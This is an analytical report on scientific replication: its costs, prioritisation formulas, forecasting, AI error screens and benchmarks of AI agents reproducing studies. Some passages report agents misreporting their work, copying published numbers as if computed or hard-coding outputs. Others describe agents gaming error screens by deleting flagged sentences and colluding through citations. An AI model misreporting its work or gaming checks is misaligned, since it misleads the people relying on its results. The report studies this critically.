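| Laboratory work | 90 |
| Analysis and writing | 24 |
| Peer review of the results | 22 |
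| Total | 197 |

An AI system can draft a protocol, list the details that a paper leaves out, calculate the sample size and write the analysis code. If these tools halved the time for writing the protocol and for analysis and writing, the total would fall from 197 weeks to 170. If every stage except the laboratory work took no time at all, a replication would still take 90 weeks, so the whole process would be only a little over twice as fast. (These are averages over different numbers of papers, because many papers dropped out along the way.)

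Some of those 90 weeks went on failed attempts and waiting, which better planning or robots might reduce. But tumours take weeks to grow, and Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, concedes that these laboratories can't speed up cell growth or chemical reactions.

Adding clinics can speed up recruitment for the drug trial, but it can't shorten the follow-up. If it takes two years to find the 1,900 patients for a third trial, ten times as many clinics might find them in about ten weeks. Each patient must then take the tablets for a year, because the claim is about decline over a year. The team could instead measure a protein in the blood after a month, but that would test a different claim.

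Studying rare events takes many people as well as time. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, researchers must observe about 30,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If enough people have already taken the drug, researchers can sometimes find those patients in existing hospital records, and in that case computing does help.

More laboratories would let a field run more replications each year, which would shrink the backlog. But no single replication would be faster, so a doctor who needs an answer about a particular drug would wait just as long.

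### Proposals to raise capacity

Brodeur and Barbarioli want the US National Science Foundation to pay for a system that checks papers automatically when authors submit them to a journal. One AI agent would extract the paper's results. A second would run the authors' code and compare the output, a third would look for coding errors and irregular data, and a fourth would try reasonable alternative analyses. The system would then give each part of the analysis a green, amber or red badge. A three-year pilot would cost $10 million, beginning with 50 journals and 2,500 papers in the first year, with a target of 15,000 papers by the third.

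At that price each paper would cost about $670, roughly an eightieth of the cost of a cancer biology replication. The price and the number of papers are only targets, though, and 15,000 papers is half a percent of the three million that Brodeur and Barbarioli say researchers publish each year. The system also needs each paper's code and data, which few of the older papers in SCORE had. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound papers, people would have to sort out as many as 750 false alarms. The proposal assigns quality control to volunteer graduate students.

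Despite its name, the replication engine would carry out only reproductions and robustness checks. It could well have caught the spreadsheet error the proposal mentions, which misled the debate over government debt in the early 2010s. But the proposal also mentions ego depletion, the theory that willpower runs down with use, which lost much of its support when laboratories tested new people. Many of the ego depletion papers might have earned a green badge if their original analyses had been rerun. The engine would still be worth building, partly because it could catch coding errors before anyone spends $53,000 on replicating the results.

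In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) suggest filtering out hypotheses that conflict with established theory before any experiment. The AI-Descartes system does this by using a theorem prover to check candidate formulas that another program has fitted to data. This could save laboratories from testing formulas that contradict known physics. The natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to check against, however, and Cornelio and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for certain problems in the physical sciences. Biology and medicine would gain little from it for now.

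Funders could reserve part of their budgets for replication. The Dutch research council, NWO, began a grants programme for replication in 2016, and DARPA has paid for independent verification in some of its research programmes. With 1 percent of a $1 billion annual budget, a funder could pay for about 190 experiments a year at the cancer project's cost per experiment, nearly four times what that project completed in total.

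Money alone may not be enough to reach that number. The Brazilian coordinators told eLife that most academic laboratories aren't used to following a fixed protocol, and that institutions would have to build teams that are. They thought most laboratories could continue exploratory work. A set-aside that funds permanent replication teams therefore looks better than one that offers occasional grants to whoever applies. Google DeepMind recommends public money for shared facilities and automated laboratories, but this would help less if researchers used them mostly to test new ideas for the first time.

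Journals could also refuse to publish a finding until someone has replicated it. In the model field, that would cut published findings from 1,000 a year to 25 unless authors ran the second study themselves. Authors who did so would have a strong reason to make the two studies agree, and might use the same faulty instrument in both. At the cancer project's pace, the rule would delay each paper by nearly four years, during which other scientists couldn't learn from it or criticise it.

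Requiring replication only for some kinds of findings can work. For decades the FDA generally expected two convincing trials before it approved a drug, because a mistake could harm many patients. Genetics journals began to expect confirmation in a second group of people after many early reports of links between genes and diseases had failed to replicate. Geneticists could often do this within months because other teams had already collected suitable DNA samples.

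## Choosing which findings to replicate

A funder that can pay for 25 replications a year may have to choose among hundreds of findings. A replication helps only if its result could change what somebody does, so starting with the least believable findings or the most important ones can waste money.

### The value of a perfect replication

Suppose an agriculture ministry is deciding whether to recommend a new fertiliser. The claim that it raises yields has probability p of being true. If the ministry recommends the fertiliser, farmers gain G if the claim is true and lose L if it is false. If the ministry does not, they neither gain nor lose.

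Without a replication, the ministry should act if the expected gain, pG, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − p)L. After a perfectly reliable replication, it would know whether the claim is true and would act only if it is. The improvement depends on what the ministry would have done otherwise:

- If it would have acted, it avoids the expected loss, (1 − p)L.
- If it would have done nothing, it obtains the expected gain, pG.

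The ministry would have acted only if pG was the larger amount, so in both cases:

value of a perfect replication = the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L

Say the fertiliser claim is 90 percent likely to be true, and G and L are both $100 million. Then pG is $90 million and (1 − p)L is $10 million, so a replication is worth $10 million. If it also costs $10 million, the ministry gets $1 of value for each dollar it spends.

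A second finding, about a seed treatment, is 50 percent likely to be true, and G and L are both $40 million, so both amounts in the formula are $20 million. If this replication costs $5 million, the ministry gets $4 of value per dollar spent. It should test the seed treatment first, even though more money depends on the fertiliser.

Unlikely claims can also be worth testing if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose a claim has a 1 percent chance of being true, and acting on it would gain $10 billion if it is true and lose $100 million if it is false. A perfect replication is then worth $99 million. However, *What to Replicate?* (Isager, 2018) points out that a researcher with limited resources could run an original study instead.

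### When the replication can be wrong

Real replications miss some true effects and confirm some false ones. Suppose that a true claim replicates with probability t, which is the replication's power, and a false claim with probability f. If the ministry acts only after a success, farmers can expect to gain:

ptG − (1 − p)fL

The replication is worth this amount minus what farmers could have expected without it. If the difference is negative, the ministry does better to ignore the result, and the replication is worth nothing. With f at 2.5 percent, as in the earlier calculations, the two replications have these values:

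| Replication | Fertiliser | Seed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $10 million | $20 million |
| 90% power | $0.75 million | $17.5 million |
| 39% power | Nothing | $7.3 million |

The fertiliser replication loses most of its value even at 90 percent power, because nearly half of its failures would occur when the fertiliser has a real benefit that the test misses. At 39 percent power, the ministry should recommend the fertiliser even if the replication fails, so it has no reason to run the test.

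*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates how likely effects in experimental economics are to be "near null", before and after a replication of the original size. An effect is near null if such a replication would have less than a 5 percent chance of detecting it. A finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16 percent chance of being near null. A successful replication lowers this to 2 percent, but a failed one raises it only to 21 percent, which will rarely change anyone's decision. A funder may therefore do better to run a few large replications than many small ones.

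### Citations as a substitute for stakes

Nobody has good figures for p, G and L for most findings. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2023), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, developed a more general decision model on the same principle. They define a study's replication value as a function of its importance and of how uncertain its findings are. Isager and other colleagues then proposed a formula that needs only public information:

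replication value = citations per year ÷ √(sample size)

The score uses citations as a proxy for importance. It divides them by the square root of the sample size so that small studies, whose estimates are less precise, score higher.

The formula is easy to apply to thousands of papers, but it relies on citations, which measure attention and can be a poor guide to what is at stake. With 200 patients and 20 citations a year, the invented drug trial would score about 1.4, while a psychology experiment with 200 students and 200 citations a year would score about 14, even if nobody ever acted on its result. Researchers also sometimes cite a study as a bad example or because it failed to replicate, according to *Choosing the Target Study*, a guide from FORRT, a network that teaches open research methods.

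Sample size is also an incomplete measure of uncertainty. An AI system can run a simulation a million times, which gives the finding a replication value near zero even if a bug affects every run. The formula also can't help with a paper that an AI system has just finished, because new findings have no citations yet.

### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Researchers can estimate the chance that a finding will replicate by betting on it. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70 percent.

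Anna Dreber and colleagues published the first test of prediction markets for replication outcomes in 2015, using studies from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. Traders predicted 71 percent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 58 percent for a survey of participants' beliefs, according to The Psychologist. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported replications of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, of which 13 succeeded, according to Orbiter. Traders predicted about 85 percent of those outcomes correctly, compared with the 62 percent they would have scored by predicting success every time.

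SCORE applied human forecasting to 3,000 papers. One team used surveys and markets, and another, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim before giving estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (2026) compares both sets of forecasts with 37 high-powered replications. Each set had an AUC of 0.76, so a finding that replicated had a 76 percent chance of ranking above one that didn't, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

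| Forecasters | Outcomes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Traders, psychology (2015) | 41 | 71% |
| Traders, *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | About 85% |
| SCORE surveys and markets (2026) | 37 | 73% |
| SCORE discussion groups (2026) | 37 | 68% |
| People without a psychology doctorate | 27 | 59% |
| The same task, with the strength of the original evidence | 27 | 67% |

The forecasters assessed different findings, so the table can't show which method is best. The last two rows come from *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, and they suggest that much of the skill is noticing how strong the original evidence was.

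Traders also tend to be too optimistic. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found that market prices implied 70 percent of 28 classic psychology experiments would replicate, but only 57 percent did. Earlier markets had overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points on average.

Vu and Faridani forecast replication results from statistics alone, combining each finding's p-value with the spread of results in its field and the planned size of the replication. They compared their forecasts with market prices using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and forecasting 50 percent every time gives 0.25. Across 70 replications, their method scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220.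 The statistical forecast costs almost nothing, and the difference in scores is too small to show which is more accurate, though the markets did better on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments.

### Machine forecasts

In 2020 Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi trained a model on the text of papers whose findings had or had not replicated. It correctly predicted replication for 65 to 78 percent of papers outside its training data, and it was more accurate when using a paper's words than its reported statistics. This is hard to reconcile with how well Vu and Faridani's method did without using the text of any papers.

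According to The New York Times (2026), a DARPA official wondered whether AI could predict a study's trustworthiness, but scientists first needed far more replications to learn from. Three teams in DARPA's SCORE program then built forecasting systems. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. This may be partly because the teams designed the systems to predict experts' assessments, which are often wrong.

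The Center for Open Science has since run a public competition with three rounds:

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Highest-rated fifth that replicated | Lowest-rated fifth that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points more than the lowest | – |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

The third round used studies of health behaviour instead of SCORE claims. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that this change, the lower replication rate and the small sample may all have contributed to the weaker scores. A funder moving to a new field would face the same difficulty. These figures also count only each team's best set of predictions, picked after the outcomes were known, so they somewhat overstate the teams' accuracy. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability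 Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a Brier score consistently below 0.20 as the standard for practical use.

Other recent results are mixed. *SciPredict*, which tested how well language models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, found them about as accurate as human experts but poor at identifying which of their predictions were reliable. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade in markets alongside programs trained on 402 earlier replications. These markets matched or beat program-only markets in four of six fields, but each field had only five claims, so one surprising outcome could change the comparison.

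A funder can't simply use these forecasts as p in the formula, because a true finding may fail to replicate. If q is the forecast chance of success:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

If a false claim has a 2.5 percent chance of replicating (f), a 50 percent forecast of successful replication implies that the claim is 54 percent likely to be true when the replication has 90 percent power, but 83 percent likely when it has 60 percent power. A funder that confused the forecast with the probability that the claim is true would spend too much on replicating sound findings with small effects.

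Forecasts are already good enough to help decide which findings to test first, but not to replace the tests, since about four in ten of the highest-rated claims in the competition's last round failed to replicate. Most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from the social and behavioural sciences, so a funder of cell biology should trust such forecasts less.

### Reading papers for errors first

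Before paying for a replication, a funder can have a language model look for mistakes in the paper. If the abstract contradicts the results, or an equation is wrong, an expert may be able to reject the claim without new data.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that led to corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found only 21.1 percent of them, and only 6.1 percent of the errors it reported matched a known one. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single request to a newer model would have caught more than half of 29 SPOT errors, and that Google's full tool would have caught nearly all of them. Those 29 errors were all in equations or proofs, from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

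In two larger tests in 2026, researchers planted errors in real papers. In one, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers. Their own system, Skepthical, found 71 percent of the errors in astrophysics and 77 percent in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61 and 81 percent.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. A reader who suspects p-hacking would want that information, but no system flagged that it was missing.

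Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested two checkers on mathematics papers that their authors had later corrected. Both checkers missed about 40 percent of the known errors, even with eight attempts per paper.

A screen is less useful the more false alarms it raises. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, but he did not measure how many of the extra comments were right. Zubeldia and colleagues checked the flags that each system raised on unaltered papers. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent were false, but among flags about mathematics from the leading systems, 30 percent were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Skepthical's false-flag rate was 3 to 4 percent, but the experimenters used its mathematics module to judge whether mathematical flags were false,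 so that figure deserves some caution.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a fatal error, and a screen flags 70 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. A funder that dropped every flagged paper would discard more sound papers than flawed ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* recommends that experts review the flags. At $500 a paper, reviewing all 160 would cost $80,000, about as much as one and a half of the cancer project's experiments.

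Passing the screen should raise confidence only slightly, since lucky results and careful forgeries can pass too. If the data and code are available, reproduction and robustness checks are the next steps before an expensive replication.

### When authors know the selection rule

Once authors know how a funder picks findings, they can adapt to the rule without making their findings more reliable. Groups of AI agents could cite one another's papers to attract a replication, or split a finding across several papers so that none looks important enough to test. If the funder trusts small p-values, authors have a reason to search through more specifications, a risk Vu and Faridani mention when discussing stricter significance thresholds. If the funder uses a text-based forecast, authors can reword the paper until the forecast improves.

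Error screens are especially vulnerable to gaming because they cost so little to run that an AI system can check its draft, revise it and repeat until the flags disappear. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that AI research systems use such tools to audit themselves, but also list gaming of known weaknesses as a risk. Self-auditing improves a paper when the system corrects a wrong equation. But current screens often miss omissions, so a system rewarded for fewer flags may also learn to delete the flagged sentence. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* proposes using its benchmark to develop a training reward for frontier models, which would strengthen this incentive if the checker also missed omissions.

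Choosing some replications at random makes the rule harder to evade. If 100 findings a year matter enough to test, a funder with 25 replications could choose 20 by value and draw five at random from the other 80. Each of those 80 would have about a 6 percent chance of being tested, however well its authors had gamed the rule. The funder could also use the random tests to check whether its forecasts were still accurate, though at five a year this would take several years. In exchange, the funder would give up five replications that looked more valuable.

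A funder could also keep its forecasting model secret until it has made its choices. Secrecy makes the model harder to game, but it also makes favouritism harder to detect, so the funder should publish its estimates afterwards.

Today the people who run replications often choose the targets themselves. One coordinator chose the 28 classic experiments that Chandrashekar and colleagues studied, using factors such as influence on later research. *The process of replication target selection in psychology* describes a more systematic approach, in which researchers build a shared list of considerations through a Delphi process. In this process, experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

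Psychologists can judge whether a method is sound, but they may not know how much harm a mistake would do. It would be better to ask forecasters for p, laboratories for the cost, and the people who would use the finding for G and L. A body with no stake in the outcome should then make the choice, since a company that sells an AI research system would be tempted to pick the findings most likely to replicate. Users won't always agree on the values. If the invented drug doesn't work, an insurer loses the price of the tablets, while a patient may lose a year they could have spent on another treatment. The funder can calculate the ranking with each figure and see whether a different trial comes first.

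## AI agents as replicators of computational studies

An AI agent can attempt to replicate a study by itself if the original was done entirely on a computer, because the work needs no mice, patients or laboratory bench. How well agents do depends largely on what they start with. The easiest task is to rerun code that the authors supply. Rebuilding an analysis from the text of a paper is harder, because papers leave out many details. Testing the claim on data that the original study did not use is harder still, and only this last task is replication.

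### Rerunning supplied code

Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. When CORE-Bench appeared in 2024, the best agent got 19 percent of its hardest tasks right, although the original studies' code and data were available. In a later evaluation, an agent using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 51 percent. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) cites these results and reports much higher scores on its own benchmark.

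SocSci-Repro-Bench contains 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Each agent received a folder with a paper's data and code, but not the paper itself, and was asked for specific results. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 percent of the tasks right, and Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 percent. Their scores for complete papers were lower, at 78 and 36 percent respectively, because one wrong answer can make a whole paper count as a failure.

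Much of the difficulty was in getting other people's code to run. Scripts pointed to folders on the author's computer or needed software that the package didn't list. Claude Code repaired every such fault, while Codex gave no answer on 18 percent of tasks. When Codex did answer, it was wrong about a quarter of the time. A wrong answer from a checker is worse than no answer, because nobody can distinguish it from a discrepancy in the paper without redoing the work.

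The agents might have remembered the published results instead of computing them. To test this, the experimenters asked each agent to identify the papers from the anonymised files. Claude Code correctly named the title, authors, journal and year for six of the 54 papers, and Codex for none. Both agents also did about as well on papers published after their training data ended as on earlier ones. Memory therefore probably explains little of their performance.

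The 93.4 percent figure measures the agent's performance, not the reproducibility of social science. Apart from ten tasks with missing data or code, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out identically when a person ran the code three times, and untested replication packages are messier.

Matthew Schwartz, Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro ran a language model on 4,452 such packages from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78 percent) of the articles or their appendices, according to the abstract that the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) quotes in *Merging LLMs and economics research*. SCORE found far fewer problems, reproducing 91 percent of papers with data and code, but its analysts checked selected claims and accepted approximate matches. If the model flags an article for a wrong digit in an appendix table, the 78 percent figure is a poor guide to how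 many conclusions are wrong.

Machine learning papers did badly in a similar exercise. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that SAI Labs had agents test 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the supporting materials and reran experiments where they could. Among the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, they reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80 percent of the claims in only eight. Missing files, too little computing power, mistakes by the agents and false claims could all explain these results. Without a breakdown of the causes, the results are a poor guide to how many of the papers are wrong.

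### A trial with human teams

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared people and AI directly. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose two new robustness checks.

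Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. People in the AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and were told not to read the paper, code or data themselves. The organisers counted an error as major if it could in theory affect the claims being tested.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
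| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The 37 percent figure for the AI-led teams is out of date because those teams relayed files to 2024 chatbots, whereas current coding agents can open a folder, run the scripts and repair them without help. Brodeur and colleagues call the figure a lower bound on what AI could do.

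The difference in major errors is more worrying. The AI-assisted teams could do everything the human-only teams did, yet they found fewer than half as many, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.006). Perhaps they trusted ChatGPT to read code they would otherwise have read line by line, but the trial wasn't designed to find out why. Somebody should repeat it with current agents, since most people who check papers will presumably use one.

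Reproduction by people is also fairly cheap. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 per study across ten leading economics journals. An agent therefore saves a journal a few hundred dollars on each paper the journal would have checked anyway. The larger benefit is that agents can check the thousands of papers that no journal would have paid a person to check.

### Rebuilding an analysis from the text

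Many authors release no code, so anyone replicating their work has to write it from the paper's description. PaperBench (2025) tested how well agents could do this for machine learning papers. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the best agent scored 27 percent, while human experts scored 41 percent under comparable conditions.

Agents now do much better on some kinds of paper. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, studied 20 papers that used SEER, an American cancer registry. They gave each paper and the registry's data to an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the analysis code itself. They divided the papers' findings into 2,190 small claims, such as a mean age at diagnosis of 63 for women with a rare breast cancer. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the agent's figure was within 5 percent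 of the published one.

The agent reproduced 77.4 percent of the claims, from 53 percent in one paper to over 99 percent in another. Of the 420 claims it failed to reproduce, 60 percent failed because of the data. For instance, the registry dropped Detroit from its releases in 2022, so the current files are missing patients that some older studies counted. Liu and colleagues attributed only 48 failures, or 11 percent, to mistakes by the agent. The agent reproduced 87 percent of the claims that had no data problems.

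This is impressive, but the agent could see the published numbers. Suppose a paper doesn't say whether it counts patients whose cancer was found only after death. An agent aiming for 63 can try both definitions and keep the one that gives 63. That is a sensible way to work out the original method, but it makes agreement less convincing as a check. A second agent examined the methods, which should catch a copied number but might not catch a convenient choice between two reasonable definitions.

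Liu and colleagues then tested how well the findings held up under other defensible analyses. Of 579 findings the agent had fully reproduced, it flagged 55 (9.5 percent) as having at least one analytic choice that could seriously change a main conclusion. Experts reviewed ten of the flags. They found no consequential change under a defensible alternative in nine, and the tenth needed further review.

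They conclude that these medical papers are robust to the alternatives tested, unlike the social science datasets in earlier studies of AI analysts. They may be right, but the test excluded every finding that the agent couldn't fully reproduce, and the methods behind those findings were the hardest to determine. An analyst also has fewer choices when counting cancer cases than when estimating a policy's effect.

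Results are much less encouraging in fields that use specialised software. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sets 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. An agent receives a paper, a description of the required evidence and the simulation software that researchers in the field use. It must build the model, run it and submit a package that repeats the whole experiment with one command. The graders then delete every output, run the package in a clean environment and score only what it regenerates, so an agent can't earn marks by copying numbers from the paper.

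The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, earned 59.08 percent of the available marks on average. It scored above 90 percent, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 tasks, or 13.98 percent. On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents achieved full reproduction, although an expert had already produced a working solution to each.

The 90 percent threshold is demanding, because a typical task has 38 separate criteria and an agent that earns 85 percent of the marks counts as having failed. But the lost marks weren't trivial. Agents were better at building and running models than at showing that the output supported the claim. On one task, which concerned a device for coupling light into a chip, the GPT-6 Astra agent received full marks for running the simulation and 42 percent for validating the result. Somebody who looked only at whether the program finished would have missed the problem. (GPT-5.6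 Sol did much of the grading and was also one of the contestants, which is untidy, though automatic checks supplemented it.)

### Training an agent to replicate

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tried to train an agent to replicate computational studies. They made 310 tasks, called Replica, by blacking out one results figure at a time in 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science. The agent has an hour and a share of one GPU to produce the missing figure. If the original experiment was too big to run within those limits, the agent has to design a smaller one that tests the same claim.

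Falck and colleagues' agent, Faraday, is a fairly small model that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, to write the code. After training on 242 of the tasks, Faraday scored 6 percent higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5 on the other 68. The researchers report that it also less often hard-coded outputs or took shortcuts that made its results look better.

GPT-5.5 judged these comparisons, but it was also a tool Faraday used and one of Faraday's rivals. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work where the judge had favored it, which is reassuring but doesn't cover cases where the judge might have missed something.

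A deeper problem is that the scoring rules reward agreement with the published paper. Two of the judge's five scores measure how closely the new figure matches the published one and how well it supports the paper's claim. If the claim is false, an honest replication should score badly on both. This may do little harm during training, since most well-known papers are presumably right about their main results. But a funder wants a replicator that will report failures, and this reward gives an agent an incentive not to. It would be safer to train agents on a mixture of true and false claims and reward them for telling the two apart.

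Replica also shows that rebuilding and replication can overlap. An agent that trains a new model collects new observations, while an agent that rebuilds a table of cancer cases from the same registry does not.

### Testing the claim on new data

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 claims that human teams had already tried to replicate for SCORE. Twenty of those replications had succeeded and 19 had failed, so an agent that always confirmed the published result would be right only about half the time.

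Agents had great trouble finding new data. For 19 of the claims, they had to search the web for data that the human teams had used. The best agents found everything they needed for only three of the 19, and no agent found even one useful source for more than 12. The experimenters then supplied the correct data so that a failed search wouldn't ruin the later stages.

In the main test, which supplied both data and code, GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team for 30 of the 39 claims, or 77 percent. That is not far above the 68 to 73 percent of outcomes that SCORE's forecasters predicted correctly on a similar set of claims without seeing any new data. Some mistakes arose when agents translated code into another programming language and changed the results without noticing. When GPT-5 was given the data but had to write the code itself, it agreed with the human teams less often.

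Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, and three other models that are no newer. The scores on SocSci-Repro-Bench suggest that current agents would make fewer coding mistakes. It is less clear whether they would also find the right data, because that requires judging which other dataset would fairly test the claim.

Sometimes the passage of time provides new data for a replication. Roger Pielke, who studies disaster losses, reported with Chris Landsea in 1999 that hurricanes did much more damage in the United States in La Niña years, when part of the tropical Pacific is unusually cool, than in El Niño years, when it is warm. In 2026 he used Claude Code to repeat the analysis for the original 73 years and then apply it to the 28 hurricane seasons since. The relationship held in both periods. Pielke and Landsea could not have fitted their 1999 analysis to the later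 seasons, so this is a real replication, although Pielke had an interest in the answer.

Experiments on people are harder for agents to replicate, because somebody has to recruit the participants. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post from February 2026, predicts that agents may soon be allowed to run online studies themselves. It suggests that a replication project that once took years could take one graduate student a summer. It also proposes that agents generate artificial data with the same structure as the original data. Such data can test whether a statistical method works, but not whether a claim about real people is true.

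Designing a fair test takes scientific judgement as well as engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Falck and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents struggle with the scientific side of replication. Two projects is a small sample, but the pattern matches *PaperBenchX*, where agents ran simulations more reliably than they validated the results.

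### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In late October 2026, an AI check of published research led to a political dispute. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have published influential estimates of the richest Americans' income and wealth, which they have used to argue for a wealth tax. According to a website called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, AI agents had audited 138 of their papers and found 2,035 problems. Cowen (2026) publicised the website in a blog post of the same title, which Elon Musk spread further. Californians were to vote on a tax on billionaires six days later.

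The method had some good features. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately, using the authors' data where they could. A third agent then tried to refute each alleged problem and discarded the ones it refuted. The website lists the objections to each paper, and many are specific enough for an economist to check. For example, a paper on Danish pensioners attributes a change in their savings to a cash payment, and the objection is that the savings limit for that payment also applies to a health subsidy.

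The audit called 147 of the problems serious. Pielke reports that it classed 53 of these as defects and 94 as contested choices, so nearly two-thirds of the serious "errors" were matters on which economists could disagree. Pielke also reports that the audit found nothing severe enough to overturn any paper's core result.

Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed to the timing. According to *Proposición 40*, an opinion column in El Espectador, he also replied that many of the supposed errors were methodological choices, that other economists had already debated the papers, and that later work had improved on them. The column adds that Harvard economist Jason Furman used AI to argue that the audit was itself biased. Voters rejected the tax, with 53 percent against.

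Readers can't settle this dispute, because the auditors didn't release their code or data. It's also unclear who the auditors are. Pielke describes them as anonymous, while El Espectador says Cowen asked an AI for the evaluation himself.

The missing material matters most for interpreting how often the audit found exaggeration. Among major and moderate problems that clearly made a paper's claim look stronger or weaker, 97 percent made it look stronger than it should. If this figure is right, it suggests that the authors' choices consistently favoured their conclusions. But the agents would have found mostly exaggeration if they had been told to look for it. The third agent also graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim, so it might have given a low grade to a mistake that made the claim too weak. The prompts and the discarded findings would help readers tell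 these explanations apart.

A comparison group would also help readers interpret the Saez and Zucman audit. Refine, a company that checks research, used AI models and a human reviewer to check 100 recent papers accepted by the top five economics journals. It flagged 4,158 issues, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, or about 42 per paper, and found a grave error in one paper in ten. The audit found about 15 issues per paper but reported at least one serious problem in 69 percent of papers. Saez and Zucman's work therefore looks better than average by number of issues and much worse by serious errors, but neither comparison is fair because the two exercises used different tools and definitions. The auditors could have run their own system on papers by economists who argue against wealth taxes and published both sets of results.

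An AI check is a claim about data, so it needs an evidence package as much as the original paper does. As Pielke writes, "replications must also be replicable." Besides the usual code, data, prompts and records, the package should contain the findings that the agents discarded. If the checker has a stake in the answer, the package should also include a plan registered before the first run. Without these, each of the 2,035 entries is a lead to follow up, but the totals have little value as evidence.

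### How many checks are ten agents?

The Saez and Zucman audit used two models from different companies, but this doesn't guarantee two independent checks. Agents can make the same mistake, for example if they can see the expected answer.

Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that no agent could complete because the data or code was missing. The correct response was to say so, and Claude Code and Codex both did this every time when they had only the files. When the experimenters also gave them the published paper, Claude Code's rate of correct refusals fell to 63.3 percent and Codex's to 90 percent. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper and report it as if they had computed it. The exact rates are uncertain because each agent ran the ten tasks only three times, with 11 wrong answers from Claude Code and three from Codex. But agents that copy the published number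 will agree with each other, and a reader who sees only their answers will count each one as a successful reproduction.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much such overlap costs. Suppose that n checks each estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two checks have a correlation of r. If each error has a variance of σ², the variance of the average is:

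σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

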